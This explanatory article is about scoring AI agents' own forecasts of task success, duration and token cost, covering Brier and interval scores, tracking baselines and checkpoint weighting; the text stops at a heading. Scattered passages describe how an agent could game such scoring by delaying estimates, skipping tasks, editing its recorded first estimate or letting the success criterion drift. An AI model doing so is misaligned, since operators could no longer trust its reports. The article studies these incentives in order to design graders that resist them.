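# How to tell genuine updating from after-the-fact tracking in AI agents' estimates

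## How agents state estimates during long tasks, and how such estimates are scored

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line or web search and reading each result before choosing the next step. Because the work can take a long time and can end in failure, developers and users often ask the agent to forecast along the way how likely it is to succeed, how long the task will take, and what it will cost. Later forecasts are usually better. Some of that improvement may be insight into what was coming, but some comes only from reading results the agent had already received, so a grader who wants to reward insight has to distinguish the two.

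A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, from the first step to the end. Its outcome, Y, is 1 for success and 0 for failure. In the formal setup of Hathidara (2026), *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, the agent at step t has a history h_t, made up of the prompt, its earlier actions and the environment's responses. It produces an action and a confidence c_t between 0 and 1, which should be as close as possible to P(Y = 1 | h_t), the probability of eventual success given that history. The estimate path is the sequence of these confidences over one run, and all of them are scored against the same Y. The path can be long. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, allowed agents up to 70 tool calls on each of 499 software repair tasks and asked after every call for the probability of success.

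A prompt can ask an agent whether the run will succeed or whether the next step will be useful, and these are different forecasts. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) mainly used a next-step prompt, which asked agents on web research tasks how likely the current search was to return relevant information. An agent can sensibly answer 30 percent to that and still expect to finish the task, because a failed search sets it back only slightly and it can try another.

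### What agents estimate, and who uses the answers

Agents are usually asked to estimate whether they will succeed, but some papers ask them to estimate duration or cost. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) uses a one-line prompt to ask how many seconds or minutes a task will take. On agentic tasks, the answers were five to ten times too high. Cost is usually measured in tokens, the fragments of text by which providers bill. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) has a coding agent inspect the repository and, instead of fixing the bug, predict how many tokens it would use in each phase of the work, such as initial reading, test setup, debugging and verification. This is close to forecasting milestones as well as cost. *BAGEN* (2026) asks in the middle of a run, and the agent must give a range for the tokens it still needs or answer "impossible".

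Forecasts of token use also show why revised estimates are hard to grade. *TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) notes that token use on a single task can differ up to 30-fold between runs, so a forecast made at the start is bound to be rough. After k calls to the model, the revised total is S_k + R_k, where S_k is the number of tokens already used and R_k is the forecast of the remainder. This total can become more accurate as the run proceeds even if the agent gets no better at forecasting. Suppose a run will use one million tokens and the agent always forecasts half of the true remainder. Its total is wrong by 500,000 tokens at the start, but by only 50,000 once it has used 900,000.

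People use such estimates for four kinds of decision. The earliest is whether to start the task. In one experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered a model a series of contracts that each paid $1 if it solved a coding task and charged $1 if it failed. If the model succeeds with probability p, its expected profit is 2p − 1, so it should accept only when p exceeds one half. A model that overestimates its chances takes contracts that lose money.

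Some estimates are used to decide whether to stop a run early. In *StopLoss* (2026), a small separate model looks at a coding agent's last three actions and their results at steps 5, 8, 11 and so on, and aborts the run if failure looks likely enough. The threshold is set on runs that succeeded, to limit the number of good runs it aborts. *EarlyEval* (2026) halts a benchmark run as soon as either success or failure looks statistically evident, and records the predicted outcome in place of the real one. There is now a good deal of such work, and *Termination Lag* (2026) cites recent studies that question how well the predictions support stopping or restarting.

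A supervisor may also use an estimate to decide whether to step in, by asking for a check or handing the task to a person. At the end, someone has to decide whether to trust the result. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes an arrangement in which work with a high estimate is accepted without review and work with a low one goes to a human reviewer. An estimate good enough for this final decision may have arrived too late for the earlier decisions.

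### Where the number comes from

The simplest method is to ask the agent to write a number from 0 to 100 next to each action, which a program then reads. This works with any model, including those whose internals are not public, as long as the agent produces the number. Hathidara counts a missing or garbled answer as a neutral 0.5, and in one test environment the untrained model gave a well-formed answer only 8 percent of the time. Its estimates there had almost no relation to the outcome, but this reflects its formatting as much as its self-knowledge.

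Another method gives the record of the run to a second copy of the same model and asks that copy for the estimate. Kaddour and colleagues did this on 100 difficult coding tasks. Before the work began, the copy could read the repository but could not run or change code. At 25, 50 and 75 percent of the run, it saw the agent's steps so far, and at the end it saw the proposed patch. Because the same model made every estimate, differences between the estimates came from the information and the prompt, not from differences in model ability.

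A third way to get an estimate, without asking the agent, is to use token probabilities. A language model assigns a probability to each token it might write next, and researchers can average these probabilities over an answer or measure how spread out they are (the entropy). Li and colleagues had to restrict their study to models with openly published weights, because closed models do not expose the full probabilities. Open weights also let researchers train a small classifier on the model's internal activations, as in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026).

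These methods often disagree, partly because token probabilities measure how predictable text is. An agent can be quite certain which command to type next and have no idea whether the project will work. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points higher than token-probability confidence on the same questions. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that token probabilities explain 4.9 percent of the variation in stated confidence. Both results concern single questions, but there is little reason to expect the two signals to agree better over a fifty-step run.

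Token probabilities also depend on the text that comes before the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, held the answers of five open models fixed and changed only that preceding text. The average token score for the same answers was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced them. The models' stated numbers were better at separating right answers from wrong ones after the bare question, while the token scores were better after the original prompt. A claim that one method beats the other therefore means little unless it specifies the exact prompt.

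A second copy of the model is no less sensitive to wording. On one task in Kaddour and colleagues' study, a copy asked to review a one-line patch gave it an 85 percent chance of being correct. A copy asked to look for bugs first noticed that a later function would drop the new field, and gave the same patch 25 percent. The patch failed, but this example was hand-picked. Across the whole study, the bug-hunting prompt reduced overconfidence by at most 15 points.

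A stated number may not reflect anything inside the model that guides its behaviour. Barkan and colleagues raise this concern about their own work and answer it in part. In the contract experiment, the models' decisions to accept or decline were roughly rational given the probabilities they had stated. This is decent evidence that the probabilities reflected something that guided the models' decisions, at least when the models had no reason to misreport them.

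### The Brier score

Once there is a number r and an outcome Y, a grader needs a rule for comparing them. The standard one comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, was worried that forecasters were studying the scoring system instead of the weather, and wanted a score that gave them no reason to write down anything except what they believed. In its usual modern form for a yes-or-no event, the Brier score is the squared difference (r − Y)², averaged over many forecasts. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and a constant answer of 0.5 earns 0.25. (Brier's original sums over both "rain" and "no rain", so its values are twice as large.)

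Suppose the true probability of success is p and the agent reports r. With probability p the loss is (1 − r)², and otherwise it is r², so the expected loss is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p − 2pr + r²

= p(1 − p) + (r − p)².

The agent's report r doesn't affect p(1 − p), and the other term, (r − p)², is smallest, at zero, when r = p. An agent that believes the probability is 0.6 expects to lose 0.24 if it reports 0.6 and 0.33 if it reports 0.9. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper when an honest report gives the best expected score, and strictly proper when no other report does equally well, as is true of the Brier score.

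Scoring by the plain distance |r − Y| instead of the squared difference rewards exaggeration, though it looks just as reasonable. Under this rule, the same agent expects to lose 0.48 by saying 0.6 but only 0.40 by saying 1.

Forecasts of time and cost need other measures, since the outcome is a quantity. Ouyang and colleagues report the average error in tokens and the coverage of stated ranges, which is how often they contain the true figure. When models gave their own 90 percent ranges before starting, the ranges contained the true figure 52.7 percent of the time. Coverage alone is a poor target because a range from zero to infinity always contains the true figure. The interval score that Gneiting and Raftery propose also accounts for the range's width.

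### Calibration and ranking

The Brier score combines two qualities that are worth measuring separately. One is calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If an agent is well calibrated, about 70 percent of the runs to which it gives a 70 percent chance of success should succeed. Researchers usually check this by sorting estimates into bins and averaging the gap between confidence and success rate across the bins. This average is called the expected calibration error.

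AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. *The meaning and use of the area under a receiver operating characteristic* (1982) established this interpretation for medical tests, with diseased and healthy patients in place of successes and failures. A value of 1 means every success received a higher estimate than every failure, and 0.5 is the value expected from random guessing. Halving every estimate leaves AUROC unchanged because it depends only on their order.

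The invented example below has five runs, two of them successful, and three forecasters.

| Run | Outcome Y | Flat | High | Very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| Average (success rate 0.40) | | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| AUROC | | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Brier score | | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.52 |

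The flat forecaster is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing between runs. The very high forecaster ranks every success above every failure, but anyone who took its 0.90 literally would be badly misled. The flat forecaster has a better Brier score than the very high one, and the high forecaster has the best score of the three, even though it overstates success by 27 points on average. *A Personalized Predictive Model That Jointly Optimizes Discrimination and Calibration* gives a reason to report ranking and calibration separately, which is that a forecaster with poor calibration can still get a good Brier score if its ranking is good.

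Real runs show the same split between calibration and the ability to rank tasks. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, GPT-5.2-Codex solved 35 percent of the tasks. Its estimates before starting had a Brier score of 0.33, worse than the 0.23 that a constant answer of 0.35 would have earned. Their AUROC of 0.62 suggests some ability to tell easy tasks from hard ones, but the evidence is weak because the uncertainty interval runs from 0.50 to 0.75. For the estimates made after the work, a standard statistical rescaling reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01. It did not change the order of the estimates, which was poor, with an AUROC of 0.58. Miscalibration is often easy to correct with past data, but it is harder to make up for missing information about which runs will fail. Brier similarly warned in 1950 that a good match between forecast and observed frequencies does not establish that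 the forecasts are useful.

### An accurate estimate that helps nobody

A hypothetical coding agent gives itself a 70 percent chance of success at the start of a run and 65 percent halfway through. It then runs the project's tests, they all fail, and it lowers its estimate to 2 percent. The run ends in failure. The squared errors of the three estimates are 0.49, 0.42 and 0.0004, so the last estimate scores almost perfectly.

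The estimate is also useless. By then the money has been spent, it is too late to stop early, and the patch has just failed all its tests, which is reason enough to distrust it. A one-line program that prints 0.02 whenever every test fails would have received the same score.

The Brier score is working correctly here, because the agent reported what it believed and a proper rule rewards that. The loss is low mostly because the question became easier. Its p(1 − p) term is 0.21 when the true chance of success is 0.7, but only about 0.02 when that chance is 0.02. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only when they refer to exactly the same set of situations, and the start of a run is very different from the moment after its tests have failed. If a grader averages the Brier score over the whole estimate path, an agent can earn most of its credit by post hoc tracking,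 that is, by moving its estimate to match results that any observer could already see.

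## What separates updating from tracking

To withhold credit for post hoc tracking, a grader has to specify what an estimate must add to results that everyone can see. Let V_t stand for the visible results up to step t. On a coding task these might be the tests that have passed or failed so far, the error messages and the number of steps used. The agent's estimate at that step is c_t, and the outcome is Y, as before. The test is whether knowing c_t improves the prediction of Y for someone who already knows V_t. It compares two probabilities:

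b_t = P(Y = 1 | V_t)

q_t = P(Y = 1 | V_t, c_t)

Genuine updating is revising an estimate so that it carries information about Y beyond V_t, so q_t differs from b_t in at least some runs. Post hoc tracking is revising an estimate only to match V_t, so q_t equals b_t in every run. Random revisions also leave q_t equal to b_t, so this result shows only that the agent added no information about Y beyond V_t. Kaddour and colleagues found that GPT-5.2-Codex's average estimate fell from 0.67 a quarter of the way through a run to 0.47 at three quarters, but it fell about equally in runs that succeeded and runs that failed.

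The definition has a direct link to scoring. Holzmann and Eulert (2014), in *The role of the information set for forecasting*, proved that if forecasters use their information correctly, extra information never worsens the expected score under a strictly proper rule. It improves the score unless it has no bearing on the outcome once the rest is known. For the Brier score, the improvement is

E[(b_t − Y)²] − E[(q_t − Y)²] = E[(q_t − b_t)²],

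the average squared distance between the two probabilities. Tracking earns exactly zero.

An agent with a good initial insight can pass this test at every step by repeating its first estimate, without ever updating. A grader who wants to credit revisions should therefore add the earlier estimates, c_0 to c_{t−1}, to what the observer knows.

An agent that tracks lacks foresight, but it has not made a mistake. Any rational forecaster follows the evidence, and one with no information beyond the visible results should report exactly b_t.

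Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) argue in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* that updates shouldn't be scored by the final outcome at all, because that requires the forecaster to be clairvoyant. They gave small open models a news item about a forecasting question and compared each model's change in probability with the change among human forecasters on the website Metaculus. The models changed their probabilities far too little. The objection to scoring by outcome is fair for a single update, since 0.3 can be a good forecast of something that then happens. It is much weaker for an average over many runs, where a proper scoring rule gives the best expected score to honestly reported probabilities. Agreement with the crowd also can't replace the outcome here, because a model that only tracked the crowd, copying its every change, would get full marks.

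### Two calibrated agents

Suppose 30 percent of runs on some set of tasks succeed, and nobody watching can tell which until the result appears at step 2. Agent A says 0.3 until then and switches to 0 or 1. Agent B also starts at 0.3, but at step 1 it moves to 0.8 in a third of runs and to 0.05 in the other two thirds. Perhaps it has read the code and noticed whether the bug is in a file it can change. Over 300 runs, the expected numbers are:

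| Agent | Runs | Step 0 | Step 1 | Successes | Step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 90 | 0 or 1 |
| B | 100 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 80 | 0 or 1 |
| B | 200 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 10 | 0 or 1 |

Both agents are calibrated at every step, and both finish with perfect estimates. A grader who looked only at the beginning and the end would find no difference between them. At step 1, however, their expected Brier scores are

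A: 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21

B: ⅓(0.8 × 0.2) + ⅔(0.05 × 0.95) = 0.085.

The visible results at step 1 are the same in every run, so b_1 is 0.3 for both agents. Agent A's gain over b_1 is 0. Agent B's gain is 0.125, which is also the average squared distance of its estimates from 0.3.

### Building a tracking baseline

In real runs the grader has to estimate b_t. A tracking baseline is a simple predictor that receives only the visible results so far and returns a probability of success. A logistic regression on past runs is enough to start with:

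log(b_t / (1 − b_t)) = α + β₁(share of tests passed) + β₂(errors seen) + β₃(steps used).

The grader then fits a second regression with the agent's estimate as one more input, scores both regressions on new runs, and subtracts one score from the other. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) developed this procedure in *Conditional probing* to find out what a language model's internal representations contain beyond a simple baseline.

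Skipping the second regression and comparing only the agent's own score with the baseline's can hide real foresight. Hewitt and colleagues give the example of a representation that encodes a word's part of speech only when the word alone doesn't determine it. Such words are fairly rare, so the representation would score worse than the baseline even though everything it encodes is new. Similarly, an agent might ignore test counts but notice that the specification contradicts itself. Its estimates could score badly alone but still improve predictions when added to the baseline. *Comparing Information in Forecasts from Econometric Models* (Fair and Shiller, 1990) compared forecasts of economic growth in much the same way, by regressing the actual figures on two models' predictions together.

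Fair and Shiller also made sure that no forecast used future information, which is an easy mistake to make with agents. For example, nobody knows what share of a run is complete until it ends, because its total length is unknown until then. If a grader collects estimates at fixed percentages of a run, as Kaddour and colleagues did, a baseline should not be given both the percentage and the step count. Together they determine the run's total length, which may itself predict success. The grader should also keep all the steps of a run together when dividing data between fitting and testing, because those steps share one outcome.

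If the baseline is too weak, agents get credit for estimates that only reflect how many steps have passed. Hathidara trained a small model to state better confidence in three text environments and compared that confidence with a regression that used only step number and output length. Hathidara also removed the part of the confidence that these two quantities could predict and measured the AUROC of the remainder.

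| Environment | Step number and length only | Trained confidence | Trained, remainder | Untrained, remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 0.787 | 0.681 | 0.626 | 0.534 |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 0.855 | 0.722 | 0.677 | 0.479 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 0.799 | 0.850 | 0.811 | 0.509 |

In two of the three environments, a predictor that used nothing from the content of the run beat the trained agent. The untrained agent added almost nothing. The trained agent's remainders are still well above chance, so it added something, though part of that may be knowledge of which tasks are hard.

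A baseline can also be too strong. If its inputs include the agent's own written remarks, such as "this approach probably won't work", the agent gets no credit for the foresight in those remarks. In the extreme case, no estimate would meet the definition, because an agent computes its estimate from the history of the run, and an observer with the complete log and unlimited computing power would learn nothing from it. Hewitt and colleagues describe the same problem with encrypted text, which in theory contains as much information about a document's topic as the readable version. They propose measuring only the information that a stated family of predictors, such as linear models, can extract.

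Any finding of genuine updating is relative to a list of visible results and a type of predictor, so the grader has to declare both. *Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction* (2026) similarly treats the achievable accuracy of forecasts in general as conditional on a declared set of information. People can reasonably disagree about what counts as visible. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* counts token probabilities as observable but not the model's internal activations. For most purposes, the best list is whatever the person using the estimates would otherwise look at. If a supervisor already has a screen showing tests passed and steps used, the estimates need to improve on what can be predicted from those figures.

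There is also a theoretical reason to compare an agent with a baseline instead of testing it alone. In *Comparative Testing of Experts*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) discuss the apparent paradox that a forecaster who knows nothing but behaves strategically can pass any test of a single expert. Comparing two experts reverses that result when one of them knows the true probabilities. *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (2019) describes a comparison that is guaranteed to identify the informed expert unless the uninformed expert's forecasts are close to the informed one's. No real agent knows the true probabilities, so the guarantee does not carry over exactly, but it suggests that when a good comparison cannot separate an agent from its baseline, the agent's estimates probably added little.

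The baseline also locates the resolution point, the step at which visible evidence has effectively settled the outcome, even if the run continues. One workable rule is to use the first step after which b_t stays below 0.05 or above 0.95. From then on, if the baseline is calibrated, even a perfect forecaster can improve on the baseline's expected Brier score by less than 0.05. Including those later steps in an average mainly dilutes the differences between agents. If agents A and B each gave eight estimates after the result appeared, their average scores over all ten steps would be 0.042 and 0.0295, so the gap of 0.125 at step 1 would shrink to 0.0125 in the average. The steps before the resolution point can also be used to measure lead time, which is how far ahead estimates are already informative.

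### Hard cases

An agent may look for informative evidence early. Suppose it tries to install a required library at step 1, before writing any code, and the installation fails. It then lowers its estimate to 0.05. The error message is a visible result, so the baseline drops as well and the agent gets no credit for its estimate. Checking the library first was still a clever action, and its benefit appears as an earlier resolution point. A grader who wants to reward that action should measure how soon an agent's runs become predictable, separately from how good its estimates are.

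Running a decisive test is similar. The coding agent that dropped from 65 to 2 percent when all its tests failed revised its estimate rationally, but it was still tracking. It would have shown foresight by lowering its estimate before it ran the tests. Results can also look decisive when they are not. If three tests fail and the agent knows they were failing before it started, it may be right to stay at 70 percent while the baseline falls to 20 percent. Its estimate then adds information even though the agent hasn't revised it.

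An agent that scores zero for updating is not necessarily bad at forecasting, because some tasks give no advance evidence of how they will end. If success depends on whether an unreliable server responds at the last step, and it responds 30 percent of the time, then agent A's constant 0.3 is the best possible forecast. A zero score indicates poor forecasting only if another forecaster did better with the same information. In the two-agent example, agent B's better forecasts show that useful evidence was available.

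An estimate is harder to judge when it causes the failure it predicts. An agent may state a 0.05 chance of success and then stop trying, or an operator's rule may abort every run with an estimate that low. Either way, the estimate passes the test because it predicts failure better than the visible results do, even though the agent or the operator caused the failure. Taking the estimate from a second copy of the model, as Kaddour and colleagues did, prevents the working agent from acting on it, provided that agent never receives the number. Operators can check the effect of their rule by letting a random sample of low-estimate runs continue. These precautions matter when the estimate is meant to predict what would happen if everyone carried on as normal, but they are unnecessary if the grader only wants to know whether the run will fail.

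Finally, two agents can produce the same path for different reasons. Like B, agent C estimates 0.8 at step 1 in a third of runs and 0.05 in the rest, but it chooses the runs at random. In a successful run, both agents can give the path 0.3, 0.8, 1. Over 300 runs, B is expected to produce this path 80 times and C 30 times. Moving from 0.3 to the step 1 estimates improves B's expected Brier score by 0.125 and worsens C's by the same amount, to 0.335.

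It is impossible to tell from one path which of these agents produced it, and a single path can even be misleading. In 30 of its 300 runs, agent B estimates 0.8 and fails or estimates 0.05 and succeeds, so its squared error at step 1 is larger than A's. A path that stays at 0.3 is also ambiguous, because the agent may have missed something or there may have been nothing to notice. Genuine updating is a pattern across many runs. Reading the agent's explanation of a single run is a poor substitute for examining that pattern, partly because a reader who knows how the run ended is likely to see signs of that ending throughout the explanation.

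### Hindsight bias, and news versus noise

Psychologists call this hindsight bias. In the classic 1975 experiment, described in the reprinted paper *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), volunteers read a short account of an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. Some volunteers also read a final sentence saying that one of the outcomes had happened, which was false for most of these groups. In one version, volunteers who weren't told an outcome gave a British victory an average probability of 33.8 percent, while those told that the British had won gave it 57.2 percent. Being told an outcome raised the average probability volunteers gave it in all 24 comparisons, by 10.8 percentage points overall.

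FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one successful replication, with 890 participants, and two failed ones. Fischhoff acknowledged that some of the change might be legitimate learning. Someone who has studied four such wars, two of them Gurkha victories, can reasonably raise their estimate of the Gurkhas' chances above 50 percent after learning of a third victory.

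Hindsight bias distorts judgements about how likely something was earlier. Agent A's tracking doesn't show this bias, because its estimate of 0.3 at step 1 stays on record and was correct given what it knew. The grader is more at risk, because someone who has seen the failure may decide that the early errors made it obvious, set the baseline too high, and deny the agent credit it deserves. Recording estimates when the agent makes them and fitting the baseline to other runs by a fixed rule avoids most of this problem, however large the bias is.

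Economists also distinguish between two kinds of revision to official statistics, those that remove noise and those that add news. Mankiw and Shapiro (1986), in *News or Noise?*, studied successive estimates of growth in US gross national product. If an early figure is the final one plus a measurement error, the revision removes noise, so it is correlated with the early figure, and later figures vary less than early ones. If the early figure is an efficient forecast of the final one, the revision adds news, so nothing known at the time of the early figure predicts the revision, and later figures vary more. The growth estimates mostly fitted the news pattern, even though the revisions were large. When the preliminary figure showed no real growth, one could be only 80 percent confident that the final annual rate would lie between −2.8 and +2.8 percent.

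Agents A and B both pass Mankiw and Shapiro's test for news, but passing does not establish genuine updating. A's jump from 0.3 to 0 or 1 is pure news, even though A makes it when everyone else gets the same news. Agent C fails the test because its estimates of 0.8 fall by 0.5 on average and its estimates of 0.05 rise by 0.25. Such tests can therefore detect erratic estimates, but they cannot separate foresight from tracking without a record of what was already visible at each revision.

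### A hospital warning system

The Epic sepsis model is a well-documented case of a predictor that did well mainly after other people had noticed the problem. Many US hospitals adopted this statistical risk score to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It recalculated each patient's risk every 20 minutes from the electronic record, and its inputs included antibiotics. Doctors order antibiotics when they suspect sepsis, so a rising score could simply reflect their suspicion.

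Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested the model on 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between 2018 and 2020. Sepsis occurred in 4.9 percent of them. For each stay, they took the highest score before a cut-off, then repeated the analysis with earlier cut-offs. The AUROC was 0.87 with every score up to discharge, and 0.62 with only the scores from before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47, no better than chance, when they also excluded scores from after the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, which they took as a sign that staff already suspected sepsis. Among patients with sepsis, such an order came before the formal criteria in 84.8 percent of stays, so scores still reflected the doctors' suspicions under the usual practice of stopping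 at the criteria.

Some of the drop occurs instead because less data is available early in a stay. To estimate how much, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that did not use doctors' orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, a smaller drop than the Epic model's, which went from 0.62 to 0.47. Using each patient's highest score may also have contributed, since patients with more time to accumulate scores have more chances of a high one. Half of the sepsis patients met the criteria within 5 hours, while the median stay without sepsis was 86 hours.

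The evaluation covered one hospital system and an older version of the technology, so it doesn't show how current warning systems perform. Its cut-off is also cruder than a tracking baseline. After a doctor orders a blood culture, a risk score could still help show which suspected patients have sepsis, and a baseline that included the order would credit the score for that.

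## Scoring the first estimate and every later one

To judge a revision, a grader needs to know what the agent estimated before it and when. The comparison starts from the agent's first estimate, which the grader records before work begins and nobody can change afterwards.

### What an initial commitment contains

A probability of success is the minimum. Suppose a coding agent has to move a service to a new database within 100 steps. Its commitment could contain these entries:

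| Entry | Example | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 70% that all acceptance tests pass by step 100 | Brier |
| Time | 90% range of 3 to 9 hours | Interval |
| Cost | 90% range of 1 to 3 million tokens | Interval |
| Dated milestone | 80% that the build works within two hours | Brier |
| Conditional statement | If the build still fails after two hours, 20% chance of success | Brier, only in runs where it does fail |

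For a 90 percent range, the interval score is the width of the range plus 20 times the distance by which the true value falls outside it. Lower scores are better. If the work takes 10 hours, a range of 3 to 9 hours scores 6 + 20 × 1 = 26, while a range of 3 to 12 hours scores 9.

The entries also constrain one another. If x is the chance of success when the build works in time, then 0.8x + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.7, so x must be 0.825. If an agent gives any other figure for x, its estimates are inconsistent before it starts.

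Conditional estimates made in advance help most in telling foresight from tracking. An agent that lowers its estimated chance of success to 20 percent after two hours of failed builds may only be following events. If it wrote beforehand that two hours of failed builds would mean a 20 percent chance, and such estimates prove accurate over many runs, it predicted what the failure would mean. The agent must not control whether the condition occurs, or it can avoid conditions under which it expects to score badly.

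The grader should also choose the milestones. In *Predicting Your Own Effort*, Bacon, Chen and colleagues (2012) modelled a worker who decides how finely to split a task into separately predicted parts. The worker was more inclined to split off parts whose durations were positively correlated, so milestones chosen by the agent may reflect the scoring method as much as the structure of the task.

The record of an agent's estimates should be stored where the agent cannot edit it. Otherwise the agent could replace a bad first estimate, either on purpose or by accident while tidying a directory. INFER, a US forecasting programme, had a similar rule for people. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2022), participants could not delete or withdraw a forecast, only add a newer one.

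The success criterion belongs in the same locked record. Otherwise "the service works on the new database" can turn into "most of the service works", and a failed task that the agent had given a 70 percent chance of success gets scored as a success. INFER explained under each question how its staff would judge the answer, often by naming a data source, although the staff kept the final say. For an agent's task, the grader can store the acceptance tests themselves, the deadline, and a rule for runs that crash. If the operator changes the goal midway, the grader still needs to score the original estimate under the original criterion, separately from any judgment of the new plan.

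### Four ways to score one run

In this example, a run of 100 steps ends in failure. The agent puts its chance of success at 0.9 for the first 20 steps, sees something go badly wrong, and puts it at 0.01 for the remaining 80. The last scheme below uses four preset checkpoints, before the start and after steps 10, 25 and 50, with weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

| Scheme | Calculation | Brier score |
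|---|---|---|
| Last estimate only | 0.01² | 0.0001 |
| First estimate only | 0.9² | 0.81 |
| Average over steps | (20 × 0.81 + 80 × 0.0001) / 100 | 0.162 |
| Preset checkpoints | 0.7 × 0.81 + 0.3 × 0.0001 | 0.567 |

An agent that said 0.4 at every step would also get the respectable-looking average of 0.16. Extra steps with easy estimates improve the average too. If the agent had carried on with the doomed attempt for another 900 steps, still saying 0.01, its score would have fallen to 0.016 even though its early estimates were the same.

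Scoring only the last estimate rewards only tracking, and scoring only the first gives the agent no reason to revise honestly, or at all. Scoring at checkpoints lets the grader give more weight to the estimates that people will use. An operator deciding which tasks to start cares about the estimate before step 1, while one who wants to abort hopeless runs cares more about the estimates at steps 10 and 25.

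Hathidara's results on household tasks in a text environment show how much easy steps can improve a real agent's score. After training, the agents' Brier scores were 0.044 to 0.054 over all steps, but 0.137 to 0.157 over the first three. About 20 percent of runs succeeded, but only 5.7 percent of steps belonged to a successful run, which implies that failed runs lasted roughly four times as long. A constant forecast of 0.057 would score 0.054 over all steps, and a constant forecast of 0.2 would score 0.16 over the first three. Most of the apparent improvement from early to late therefore comes from the larger share of later steps that belong to failed runs.

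Metaculus nonetheless averages scores over time as standard. Under its *Scores FAQ*, a forecast counts in proportion to how long it stands, down to the exact timestamp. The Baseline score uses the logarithm of the probability given to the true answer, scaled so that 50 percent scores 0 and certainty in the right answer scores 100. On the failed run above, the agent would score −232 while its estimate was 0.9 and about +99 afterwards. Its average would be +32, well above the 0 it would get for answering 50 percent throughout.

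Metaculus averages scores over time because it wants forecasts to stay current. It acknowledges that forecasters with good judgement can score badly if they forget or lack the time to update, and it has considered ranking forecasters by the estimate standing at 10 percent of a question's lifetime. Agents don't have this problem, because the grader can ask for an estimate at every step. Scoring the estimate at 10 percent still suits them, provided the 10 percent is measured against the step budget and not the run's actual length.

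### Why preset weights keep honesty optimal

Suppose the grader asks for an estimate at K preset times. At time k the agent has history h_k, believes that the probability of success is p_k = P(Y = 1 | h_k), and reports r_k. With positive weights w_k chosen in advance, the total loss is

L = Σ w_k (r_k − Y)².

The expected Brier score at checkpoint k, given h_k, is p_k(1 − p_k) + (r_k − p_k)². Averaging over the histories that might arise gives

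E[L] = Σ w_k E[p_k(1 − p_k)] + Σ w_k E[(r_k − p_k)²].

If reports affect nothing except the score, they can't change the first sum. The second sum is never negative, and it is zero only when r_k = p_k at every checkpoint. Honest reporting at every checkpoint is therefore best for any positive weights, and the same argument applies to every strictly proper rule. Each checkpoint amounts to a separate question about the same outcome. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, use this reasoning to fix a score averaged over time.

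The proof still works if the weight w_k depends on results visible by time k, because the agent knows them when it reports. A grader can therefore stop counting estimates once a tracking baseline first falls below 0.05 or rises above 0.95. Waiting to see whether the baseline stays there is fine for analysing finished runs but unsafe for rewarding agents, because the weight would then depend on later events that are related to the outcome.

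### When the agent chooses the moment

An agent that can decide when to start forecasting will score better by waiting. If the agent in the failed run had given no estimate for the first 20 steps and then said 0.01, its average score over the steps with an estimate would have been 0.0001. Human tournaments have had the same problem. Schuler, Murmann and colleagues (2025), in *Individual foresight*, point out that the usual Brier average counts only the days since a person's first forecast. Some researchers fill the missing days with the average score of the people who did forecast, but the group also learns as time passes, so waiting still improves a person's score.

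Schuler and colleagues instead score a missing forecast as if the person had given every answer the same probability. When the only possible answers are success and failure, each missing estimate gets a loss of 0.25, which raises the silent agent's average to 0.05. An honest estimate never has an expected loss above 0.25, so the agent no longer gains by withholding one.

Choosing which tasks to forecast distorts scores in a similar way. Sempere and Lawsen show that a forecaster with an average Brier score of 0.09 should, to protect that average, skip every question whose probability lies between 0.1 and 0.9, even if they know the probability exactly. An honest forecast of 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.21, which would worsen the average. Agents should have to give an estimate on every task in the set.

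The schedule of questions should not depend on the agent's answers either. Ling and Manek show in *Scoring Rules for Adaptive Multi-stage Questions* that when earlier answers determine later questions, proper scores can reward dishonesty. If a grader follows every low estimate with harder questions, the agent has a reason to avoid low estimates.

### Runs that end early

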